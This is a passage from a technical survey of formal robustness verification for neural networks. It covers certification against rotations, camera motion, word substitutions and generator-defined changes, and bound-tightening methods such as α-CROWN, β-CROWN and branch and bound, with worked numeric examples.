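3. Merge these ranges by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.
4. Choose one pair of bounding lines for the merged range and use it for all parts.
5. Go on to the next layer, until the output.

In the three-pixel example, cutting the path at position 1 makes every weight linear within each part. The bounds then give exactly 1 in both parts, so the merged result is 1 instead of a range from 0 to 2.

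Building the matrices of coefficients takes most of the computation in a pass. With implicit splitting, all parts share these matrices, so the verifier builds them once. But because the parts share the same lines, the convex hull theorem still applies, so a wide range needs explicit parts as well. For their main results, Mohapatra and colleagues cut the range into intervals of 0.5° and divided each into 100 implicit parts. The table gives average certified angles in degrees.

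| Network | No split | 10 implicit parts | 0.5° intervals, 100 implicit parts each | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| The same, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
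| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

Without splitting, the certificate for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network is almost worthless because it covers only 0.008° of rotation, which moves a corner of the image by about 0.003 pixels. With both kinds of splitting, reaching 46° takes about 93 passes in each direction. The paper's description of the final angles as close to the attack's is true for digits and traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 they are only 35% to 39% as large. Narrower intervals might reduce the gap.

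Training against small pixel changes did not help with rotation. The attack fooled the network trained that way at an average rotation of 46.02°, slightly less than the 46.24° certified for the ordinary network.

The two kinds of splitting can partly replace each other. In a test with ten images on a three-layer MNIST network, the average certified rotation was 50.0° with 0.3° intervals and five implicit parts. With 3° intervals, it was 0.9° with 15 implicit parts and 30.0° with 20.

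### Bounding the whole rotation at once

In the three-pixel example, the error came from bounding each weight separately. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, which treats the final value of each output pixel as one function of the angle and finds a line below and a line above that function. DeepG works in three steps.

First, DeepG samples some angles and finds the line that fits most closely below the sampled values. In the paper's example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. A linear program returns $1.07-0.90\varphi$, which passes through the first and last points. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because at an angle of zero it equals 1.07, which is above the brightest possible value.

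Next, DeepG bounds how far the line rises above the true curve. It computes a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the difference between them, so within an interval of width $w$, the difference can exceed its value at the midpoint by at most $Lw/2$. DeepG keeps dividing the intervals with the highest upper bounds until it has determined the largest difference to within a chosen tolerance. Here the largest difference is at least 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02.

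Finally, it lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The resulting line, $0.97-0.90\varphi$, is below the curve at every angle from 0 to 45°. With more samples and a smaller tolerance, the lines approach the pair that encloses the smallest area.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with DeepPoly-style bounds computed separately for each operation in the transformation. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of the images and the separate bounds 14%. For changes in size of up to 4%, DeepG certified 75% and the separate bounds 23%. DeepG also certified a residual CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons against rotations of up to 2° on 91.1% of the images the network classified correctly. This took almost nine minutes per image, nearly all of it spent running the verifier rather than computing the lines.

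DeepG still has the convex hull problem, because its lines together describe a convex region of images, which contains every average of the rotated ones. Even an exact verifier would reject this region if the network assigned one of those averages to another class, so DeepG also needs explicit splitting.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) fits the pixel curves more closely by using several lines on each side. The resulting region is still convex, and the method, PWL, relies on an exact solver that scales poorly to large networks.

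### Faster versions for graphics processors

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe et al., 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, a much faster version of DeepG. Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise it could move up. For each point, Super-DeepG works out which slopes keep a line through that point below all the other points, then it takes the best line overall. It also replaces the repeated division of intervals with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once.

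The printed formula for the slope uses the wrong end of the interval of allowed slopes, and for the last sampled point that end does not exist, so anyone programming the method should derive the slope again.

For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, split into 1° intervals, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98 of 100 images, which were all the images the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image on a 20-core processor, and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds on a graphics card. With 6° intervals, both certified 86 images, and PWL, which uses extra lines for a closer fit, certified 91. Narrowing the intervals therefore helped more than adding lines. Super-DeepG is available as a custom operation for auto_LiRPA.

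*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses very crude bounds on a very large number of intervals. Its verifier, FGV, gives each pixel a simple range. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image.

FGV is fast enough to use during training. At each step, the training method picks a random angle for an image and penalises the network's worst possible loss over a small interval around that angle. This makes the network easy to certify with simple ranges. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, FGV certified 63.2% of 10,000 test images in under half a second each.

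FGV's results depend heavily on the training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without it, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified at most 23%, even with ten million intervals and 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 intervals in 1.9 seconds. On the network trained for FGV, the two methods certified the same share in about the same time.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image. The certified range of steering angles for a normally trained network was 180° wide when the camera image was rotated by up to 2°, so it excluded no steering angle. After the special training, the range was 5.4° wide on average, and the average error on unrotated images fell from 6.1° to 5.4°. Ordinary dropout gave a still lower error of 4.9°, but left the certified range 178° wide.

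### Smoothing: a guarantee for a different classifier

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the network's answer with a vote. It alters the input at random many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. If the winner leads clearly, a small change to the input cannot overturn the vote. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

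$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's probability, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) adapt this to image transformations in *TSS*. For shifts, their method votes over randomly shifted copies, because two shifts in a row amount to a single larger shift. Rotation lacks this property. Rotating by 15° twice gives a slightly different image from rotating by 30° once, because the program interpolates twice. TSS therefore uses pixel noise for rotation:

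1. Rotate the image to each angle on a fine grid.
2. Use the vote to certify a ball of radius $R$ around each rotated image.
3. Prove, with a Lipschitz argument like DeepG's, that every rotation between two grid angles lies inside one of these balls.

This method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter. On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of 500 test images against rotations of up to 30°, usually taking between 200 and 2,000 seconds per image. No deterministic method described here has achieved comparable results on images of that size.

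The guarantee is weaker in two ways. TSS estimates the probabilities by sampling, with a 0.1% chance of error. It also certifies the vote, not the original network, so the finished product has to use the vote too. Yang and colleagues note that this can mean running the network up to 10,000 times for each prediction.

The noise also reduces accuracy. On unrotated ImageNet images, the smoothed classifier was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attacks tried, the smoothed classifier scored 37.8% and the ordinary network 37.0%, so in this case smoothing added a guarantee but hardly any resistance to the attacks.

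For whole-pixel shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report certified accuracy of 80.8% for TSS and 65.0% for a method that checks every shift. Checking every shift is exact, so no certificate could do better on the same network. TSS scored higher only because its classifier was more robust.

### Camera movement and three-dimensional objects

Turning a camera sideways changes the perspective, which a flat rotation of the image cannot reproduce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend PWL to such changes. If the camera turns by an angle ψ, the output pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

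$$u_0=x_c+f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

where $x_c$ is the centre column and $f$ is the focal length. The new difficulty is the division. If the denominator reached zero, the source position would jump and the Lipschitz argument would fail, but in these experiments that happens only at turns of 72° or more.

The formula holds for any scene if the camera only turns on the spot. If the camera moves, nearby objects shift relative to distant ones, so the method requires a flat subject such as a road sign or a runway. An earlier smoothing method for camera motion can handle scenes with depth, but it needs a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

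The share of images certified is low. On an MNIST network, the method certified 76% of 100 images for rotations of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. On traffic sign networks, it certified no images for any of the six kinds of movement. On a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

The benchmark figures do not establish that the networks are weak, although Durand and colleagues interpret them that way. The method passes a convex region to the verifier, so a failure can come from an average image that no camera would produce. They appear to have certified each range without explicitly splitting it, and they mention splitting only as the usual remedy for large ranges. On the traffic sign networks, 178 of the 600 cases also ran out of time.

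Rotation is easier to certify for networks that read a *point cloud*, a list of points on an object's surface. Each coordinate changes smoothly with the angle, and there is no pixel grid to interpolate. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) reports that DeepPoly certified 97.8% of objects for rotations of up to 1° around one axis, without splitting the range of angles into parts. Rotations around several axes need far more parts, because the number of combinations multiplies with each axis.

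### Comparing the results and choosing a method

The literature gives three figures for DeepG's result on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°. Balunović and colleagues report 87.8%, counting only images that the network classifies correctly. Cohen and colleagues report 65.0%, counting all 100 test images. Li and colleagues report 62.5%, which is the 87.8% multiplied by the network's accuracy on the full test set, 71.2%.

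Other differences are harder to correct for:

- **Networks.** Training alone raised DeepG's certified share for two-pixel shifts on MNIST from 12% to 77%.
- **Test images.** DeepG's tests used 100 images and FGV's used 10,000. On DeepG's 100 images, FGV's 63.2% for CIFAR-10 rotations becomes 65%.
- **The question.** Mohapatra and colleagues report an average angle at which one randomly chosen rival class cannot win, not the share of images that are safe from every rival.
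- **The transformation.** Semantify-NN fills the empty corners of a rotated image by extending its edges, and FGV fills them with black. TSS blacks out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, whatever the angle. "Translation" means whole-pixel shifts in TSS but includes fractions of a pixel in DeepG.

A fair comparison would need the same network, images, range and filling rule, and would also report the time per image.

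For whole-pixel shifts and fixed patches, listing is best because it is exact and takes about a second. For an existing network of moderate size that must tolerate small rotations, Super-DeepG with narrow intervals is the natural starting point. Semantify-NN's rotation layer is no longer competitive, since Cohen and colleagues consider it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV. FGV and its training method are worth considering for someone who can retrain the network and has many images to certify.

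TSS suits networks too large for these verifiers if a small chance of error, lower accuracy and slow predictions are acceptable. These conditions rule it out for many safety-critical systems that must respond in real time. For a camera that turns or moves in front of a flat scene, Durand and colleagues' bounds are the only deterministic option among these methods. If a proof fails, a user should try dividing the range into smaller intervals before concluding that the network is at fault.

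## Word substitutions and changes produced by generative models

Rotations and hue shifts can be computed with a formula, but no formula turns a word into its synonyms or a clear street into a snowy one. For these changes, researchers either give the verifier a list of allowed replacements or train a second network to produce the changed inputs and verify it together with the classifier.

### Replacing words with synonyms

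Xu and colleagues let an attacker replace up to δ words of a sentence, each with a word from its own fixed list. To build the lists, they take the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors that keeps synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. They then use a language model to remove replacements that make the sentence much less likely.

A sentence of 32 words, the longest in the experiments, allows at most 256 single replacements. Running the network on all of them would give an exact answer, as it does for whole-pixel shifts. Allowing up to six replacements gives about 244 billion sentences, so the verifier needs bounds.

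The backward pass through the computational graph works as before and ends with a linear bound on the margin:

$$b+\sum_{t=1}^{n}W_t\,e(\hat w_t)$$

Here $e(\hat w_t)$ is the vector of the word in position $t$, and $W_t$ holds its coefficients. Each word therefore contributes one number, and the verifier has to find the replacements that make the sum smallest. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the smallest sum over the first $i$ words when exactly $j$ of them have changed. Then

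$$g_{i,j}=\min\Big(g_{i-1,j}+W_i\,e(w_i),\ \ g_{i-1,j-1}+\min_{w'\in S(w_i)}W_i\,e(w')\Big)$$

The first option keeps word $i$, and the second swaps it for the worst word on its list, $S(w_i)$. The calculation starts from $g_{0,0}=b$, and when $j=0$ only the first option exists. The final bound is the smallest of $g_{n,0},\dots,g_{n,\delta}$.

Take the phrase "quite charming film", with $b=0$ and these invented contributions to the margin for "positive":

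| Word | Contribution | Worst replacement | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| quite | 0.2 | rather | −0.1 |
| charming | 1.0 | cute | 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | flick | −0.3 |

The programme fills in one row per word:

| After the word | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quite | 0.2 | −0.1 | – | – |
| charming | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| film | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

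The entry 0.5, for example, is the smaller of −0.1 + 1.0 (only "quite" has changed) and 0.2 + 0.3 (only "charming" has changed). The last row certifies the phrase for up to two replacements. For three, the bound is negative, so the result is inconclusive.

The worst replacements lower the sum by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. Because the contributions add up, subtracting the δ largest of these drops from 1.3 gives the same bounds more quickly.

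### Results on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested a single-layer Transformer and a single-layer LSTM on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that each method certified. "Mixed" means forward plus backward bounds for the ordinary networks, and intervals plus one backward pass for the certifiably trained ones.

| Network | Training | Bounds | Accuracy | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
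|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | Mixed | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | Intervals | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | Mixed | 84.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | Certifiable | Mixed | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| LSTM | Certifiable | Mixed | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

The interval figures don't change with δ because this interval method ignores the limit and lets every word change at once. This is also why the rows for the certifiably trained networks are flat. Their training starts with each synonym's vector pulled close to the original word's and moves it to its true position over ten passes through the data. It ends with intervals alone, so the networks in effect learn to tolerate any number of substitutions.

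This training doubled the Transformer's certified share at δ = 6 but lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 5.5 points. A Transformer trained with linear bounds throughout, against a single substitution, was slightly more accurate (79.2%), but its certified share fell from 77.0% at δ = 1 to 73.9% at δ = 6.

After certifiable training, the choice of bounds mattered much less. Training and testing with intervals alone certified 76.6% for the Transformer and 76.2% for the LSTM. The LSTM's results varied by about 1.5 points between training runs, so its 0.4-point difference means little.

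### Rewording whole sentences

A synonym list does not cover typing errors, changes of word order or free paraphrase. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition, includes some of these. Its creators altered characters and words in sentences, and had a language model rephrase them. Sentence-BERT then turned every version into a vector, and the smallest box containing these vectors is the threat model. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the 30-dimensional box. One of the benchmark's two classifiers recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions.

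α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. Both kinds of result are hard to translate back into language. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that vector. In the other direction, a new paraphrase may land outside the box, because the proof begins after Sentence-BERT and says nothing about where that model puts a sentence it hasn't seen.

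### Learning a change from pairs of images

For images, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the threat model from examples. They need pairs in which one image is a changed version of the other, such as the same room under two lamps. From these pairs they train a conditional variational autoencoder. One part of it compresses the change into a short list of numbers, the *latent variables* $z$. Another part, the generator $g$, rebuilds the changed image from $z$ and the original $x$. The learned threat model is everything the generator can produce from a ball of latent variables:

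$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The generator plays the same part as Semantify-NN's extra layer, with learned weights instead of a colour formula.

Wong and Kolter trained one generator on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of severe corruption. The length of $z$ depended on the kind of corruption. A radius of 5 covers all of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost and snow.

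Training with the generator also made a network more robust. When an attacker could choose any latent vector of length up to 10.2, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 10.1%, while a network trained against such attacks had an accuracy of 55.6%.

Their certificates come from randomised smoothing, with the noise added to the latent variables instead of the pixels, and have the same 0.1% chance of error as those of TSS. About half of the real corruptions have latent vectors shorter than 3.9, and three quarters shorter than 10.2. The best smoothed classifier certified 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9. It certified none at 10.2, partly because certifying that radius at the noise level used requires all 10,000 random samples to agree.

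### One network from latent variables to answer

A deterministic verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as a single network whose input is $z$. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a learned "shear" of MNIST digits. Six tools settled all 72 of its queries, of which 64 are true and eight have counterexamples.

The problem of averages recurs with more realistic generators. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) considers a classifier that detects baldness and should give the same answer when the head turns. An encoder maps a photograph and its mirror image to two latent points, and decoding the points between them produces images of the head at intermediate angles. A convex region containing these images also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which isn't a picture of any head.

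The ApproxLine method propagates the line segment itself through the network. In a ReLU network, a straight segment bends only where some ReLU switches between active and inactive. Cutting the segment wherever this happens and mapping the pieces through the layer gives the exact result, a chain of segments. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and uses interval arithmetic on those.

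In the paper's small example, the decoder's output has two values and follows a path through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). A ReLU sets the negative first values to zero, which splits two of the four segments in half, giving six. ApproxLine encloses the first five in a box, with the first value between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5, and keeps the last segment exact. The box covers 60% of the latent line and the segment the other 40%. The classifier assigns the whole box to the intended class, but not all of the segment, so it is right on at least 60% of the line.

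This percentage is a proved limit on the share of inputs that get the right answer, so it has no sampling error. It is useful when the property fails for a few inputs. Mirman and colleagues applied the method to networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. The starting set is always a line, though, so the method covers one path between two latent points and not the region around them.

### The conditional GAN benchmark

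Another competition benchmark uses a five-dimensional region. Its networks come from a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), which trains two networks against each other. The generator receives a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The discriminator predicts whether an image is real and also estimates the distance. The benchmark feeds the generator's image into the discriminator. The verifier must prove that when the input distance varies within a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the same centre.

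There are eight networks, some convolutional and some with vision Transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. The 21 queries had a combined time limit of six hours. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 |
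| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 |

SobolBox answered all 21 queries, but it estimates the output range by sampling and searching, so the results it reports as proved are not guaranteed to be correct.

The best tools did well on these large networks probably because so few inputs vary. A verifier can split the ranges of five inputs into small parts, but this is infeasible for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. On the competition's much smaller vision Transformers, where all those values can change, α,β-CROWN left many queries undecided.

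The proofs' implications for a real car are less clear. A counterexample may mean that the generator produced an image with the vehicle at the wrong distance, or that the discriminator gave the wrong output for a correct image. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but they could share the same error because they were trained together.

The LinearizeNN benchmark is closer to an application because it places a conditional GAN in front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings. Tools must check whether the controller stays close to a simpler linear model. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, 59 of them as true.

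### Choosing the size of each part

Verifiers for changes with few parameters often spend most of their time on parts of the range that are too large to prove or needlessly small. VeeP, the 2022 verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, addresses this for what they call *semantic feature neighbourhoods*. A feature $f$ takes an image and a number, and its neighbourhood contains every image it produces up to a chosen limit:

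$$I_{f,\bar\delta}(x)=\{f(x,\delta):0\le\delta\le\bar\delta\}$$

Several features can act one after another, each with its own limit. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, all of which have formulas. The definition would also fit a generator with one latent variable, but they did not test one.

To choose its next step, VeeP measures *velocity*, the length of range proved per second. Long steps cover more, but they also take longer to prove, and the measurements fit the curve

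$$V(\delta)=\alpha\,\delta\,e^{-\beta\delta}$$

where α and β are constants that VeeP estimates as it goes. The curve peaks at $\delta=1/\beta$, so longer steps than that lose time even when they succeed. VeeP also predicts the longest step that the underlying verifier can still prove, and takes the fastest step within that limit.

With a limit of 90 minutes per neighbourhood, VeeP proved on average 96% of the largest certifiable range and took 29 minutes. Halving the range after each failure reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting it into equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than halving and 10.2 times faster than equal parts. It took 1.2 times as long as an ideal method given the best size of every step in advance.

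### Changes outside the list or the generator

The main objection to all these certificates is that they cover only what the list or the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a synonym missing from the list, or to wet snow if the generator can't produce images of it. Norm balls don't have this problem in the same form, because anyone can check whether an image belongs to one, while the set of images a generator can produce has no such simple description.

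One reply is to measure the gap. Wong and Kolter take a real changed image $\tilde x$ that the generator did not see in training and search for the latent vector that comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\tilde x\big)$$

If the remaining distance $d$ is small, the learned set nearly contains the real change. They also prove that a small enough training loss implies a small distance, though they note that real autoencoders may not reach the limit at which the distance becomes zero.

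The average distance was 0.005 for the corrupted photographs and 0.006 for a set of indoor scenes under 25 lighting conditions. If these are mean squared errors on pixels between 0 and 1, as the paper suggests, 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 per pixel, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. An ordinary network can change its answer under much smaller differences, even if the two images look nearly the same to a person. As with the imitated blur in the wildfire detector, a proof for the real image would have to allow for pixel noise of that size, which is much harder.

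The measurement also applies to the full latent ball, which has a radius of 28, whereas the certificates cover only radii well below 10.2. It is an average over collected examples, so it cannot reveal a kind of change that nobody photographed. Still, it quantifies the concern and can be used to compare two generators for the same change.

The other reply gives up proof in favour of a wider search. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, published in August, start from a requirement in plain language, such as a rule that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. An engineer lists features that should make no difference, arranged from general to specific: the vehicle in front, then its type and colour, then particular types and colours. Their tool, SeFaR, then repeats three steps:

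1. Choose features to vary, beginning with the most general.
2. Have a diffusion model, a type of image generator, alter those features in real photographs, and keep the images on which the network breaks the rule.
3. Have a model that answers questions about images look for features that the failures share, and use them to choose what to vary next.

In the driving example, failures clustered around trucks and around blue, green and teal vehicles. Teal was not on the engineer's list. In a second example, a network that detects large rocks in Mars rover images failed in dust storms, which did not occur in the available data.

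SeFaR can therefore find problems that a fixed list or a narrow generator would miss, and it gives developers the images that reveal them. It cannot show that no problems remain. Reported failures also need checking, because Mozumder and colleagues assume that the edit leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the diffusion model moves the vehicle beyond ten metres while repainting it, the rule no longer applies and accelerating is not an error. The diffusion model also cannot produce every relevant image, so the objection about coverage applies to these tests too, although they cover a much larger range of images.

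The two replies can support each other. Once engineers find through testing that dust storms cause failures, they can collect or render pairs of clear and dusty images, train a generator on them, and measure how well it covers storms not in its training data. A verifier can then check the retrained network against every strength of dust that the generator produces.

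## When the bound is too loose

When a verifier fails to prove a property, an attack is the quickest way to check whether it is false. If the attack finds a counterexample, this disproves the property. If it finds none, the result is "unknown", and it would be wrong to report the network as unsafe.

Take the two-neuron network from the explanation of CROWN, with both inputs between −1 and 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

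Suppose a user needs to prove that $f$ stays below 2.5. A search over the inputs finds outputs up to 2, and CROWN's upper bound is 3. The property is true, but neither number proves it.

Some tools follow the same order. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the verifier NNV, which first tests a fixed number of inputs. If none is a counterexample, NNV tries a coarse approximation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where feasible.

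Tuning the bounding lines is worth trying first because it often takes seconds, while dividing the problem into cases can take minutes or hours. Retraining takes longer still and produces a different network. When only a few inputs vary, input splitting may be enough, as it was for hue shifts and rotation.

### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, replaces CROWN's smallest-area rule with a search for the lower-line slopes that give the best bound on the output. If $L(x,\alpha)$ is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces with slopes α, the method looks for

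$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \min_{x}\ L(x,\alpha)$$

where $x$ ranges over the threat model. The dual-norm formula solves the inner problem. For the outer one, the program computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. It can stop at any time, because every set of slopes along the way gives a valid bound. (The paper prints a minimum over α where the lower bound needs a maximum. The printed version would select the worst slopes.)

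In the two-neuron network, CROWN's lower bound was $-2a$, with the slope $a$ set to 1. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is −2, so α-CROWN reduces $a$ to 0, where the bound is exact. The upper bound stays at 3 because it uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

Tuning the slopes can even give a tighter bound than a linear program. Verifiers that use linear programming usually compute the ranges of the hidden neurons first, by a quicker method, and keep them fixed. In α-CROWN, those ranges also depend on the slopes, so following the gradient can tighten them too. Giving every hidden neuron its own set of slopes would take too much memory, because the number of slopes grows as $L^2d^2$ for a network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. That is about 100 million for ten layers of 1,000. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shares one set among all neurons in a layer, which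 reduces the number to about 100,000.

For S-shaped functions, the verifier tunes the points where the tangents touch the curve. The gain from tuning depends heavily on the network. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tuning raised the number of certified images from 18 to 65 out of 100 on a tanh network for MNIST with six layers of 100 neurons, but only from 53 to 62 on a sigmoid network of the same size.

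### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can tighten the bound only up to a limit. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured the best result that any method can achieve by relaxing each neuron separately. They enclosed each undecided ReLU in the smallest convex region that contains its graph, a triangle with two lower edges and one upper edge. They then solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron as well as the output. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that starts from looser ranges, but not a tighter bound than this one. Salman and colleagues also proved that methods that work with the dual problem have the same limit.

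The two-neuron network's upper bound of 3 is an example of this limit. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1. Each triangle allows an output of 1.5, so the relaxed network can reach 3.

The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact verifier had a one-hour limit per problem and sometimes ran out of time, so the true error is known only to within a range.

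| Training | ε | Error without changes | Error under attack | Exact verifier | Best separate relaxation | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

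In the second row, the exact verifier proved at least 65.6% of the images safe, while the best separate relaxation proved only 38.4%. So at least 27% of the images were provably safe, but no method of this kind could prove it. The third row shows that the barrier matters much less when training already accounts for the bound.

The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum that enters it. The method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids the barrier by using the separate inputs to that sum, still one neuron at a time. In the two-neuron network, the first ReLU is at most $1+x_2$ because $x_1$ is at most 1, and the second is at most $1-x_2$ for the same reason. Adding these bounds gives 2, the true maximum.

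### Splitting neurons into cases

Salman and colleagues also suggest combining relaxation with *branch and bound*, which removes the relaxation error at one neuron after another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an undecided ReLU and divide the problem into two cases, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
2. Compute a bound for each case.
3. Discard the cases in which the bound proves the property.
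4. Repeat with the remaining cases until none are left, an attack finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

Once a case fixes a ReLU's state, that ReLU is linear and needs no triangle. The upper bounds for the two-neuron network then develop as follows:

| Case | Upper bound on $f$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1+2$ | 3 |
| First inactive | $(x_1-x_2)/2+1$ | 2 |
| First active | $x_1+x_2+(x_1-x_2)/2+1$ | 3 |
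| First active, second inactive | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| Both active | $2x_1$ | 2 |

Splitting the first neuron settles one case, since its bound of 2 is below 2.5. The other case still has a bound of 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron there. All three final cases then have a bound of 2, which proves the property.

These bounds ignore the condition that defines each case. This doesn't matter here, but it can make a proof impossible. For example, when both ReLUs are active, the network computes $2x_1$, whose minimum over the whole square of inputs is −2. But both ReLUs are active only if $x_1+x_2\ge0$ and $x_1-x_2\ge0$, and adding these conditions gives $2x_1\ge0$. A verifier that ignores them can't raise the lower bound above −2, because it has no neurons left to split. *Fast and Complete* proves that branch and bound with plain backward bounds is incomplete for this reason. Its verifier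 therefore switches to linear programs, which include the conditions, when it makes no further progress or has 12,000 open cases.

β-CROWN builds the conditions into the backward pass. If a case requires $s(x)\ge0$, then for any number β ≥ 0,

$$f(x)\ \ge\ L(x)\ \ge\ L(x)-\beta\,s(x)$$

because β$s(x)$ cannot be negative within the case. The verifier can minimise the right-hand side over the entire threat model with the usual formula, and tune β by gradient along with the slopes. In the example, β = 1 for both conditions gives

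$$2x_1-(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=0$$

which is the exact minimum. With β = 0, the bound is the same as CROWN's.

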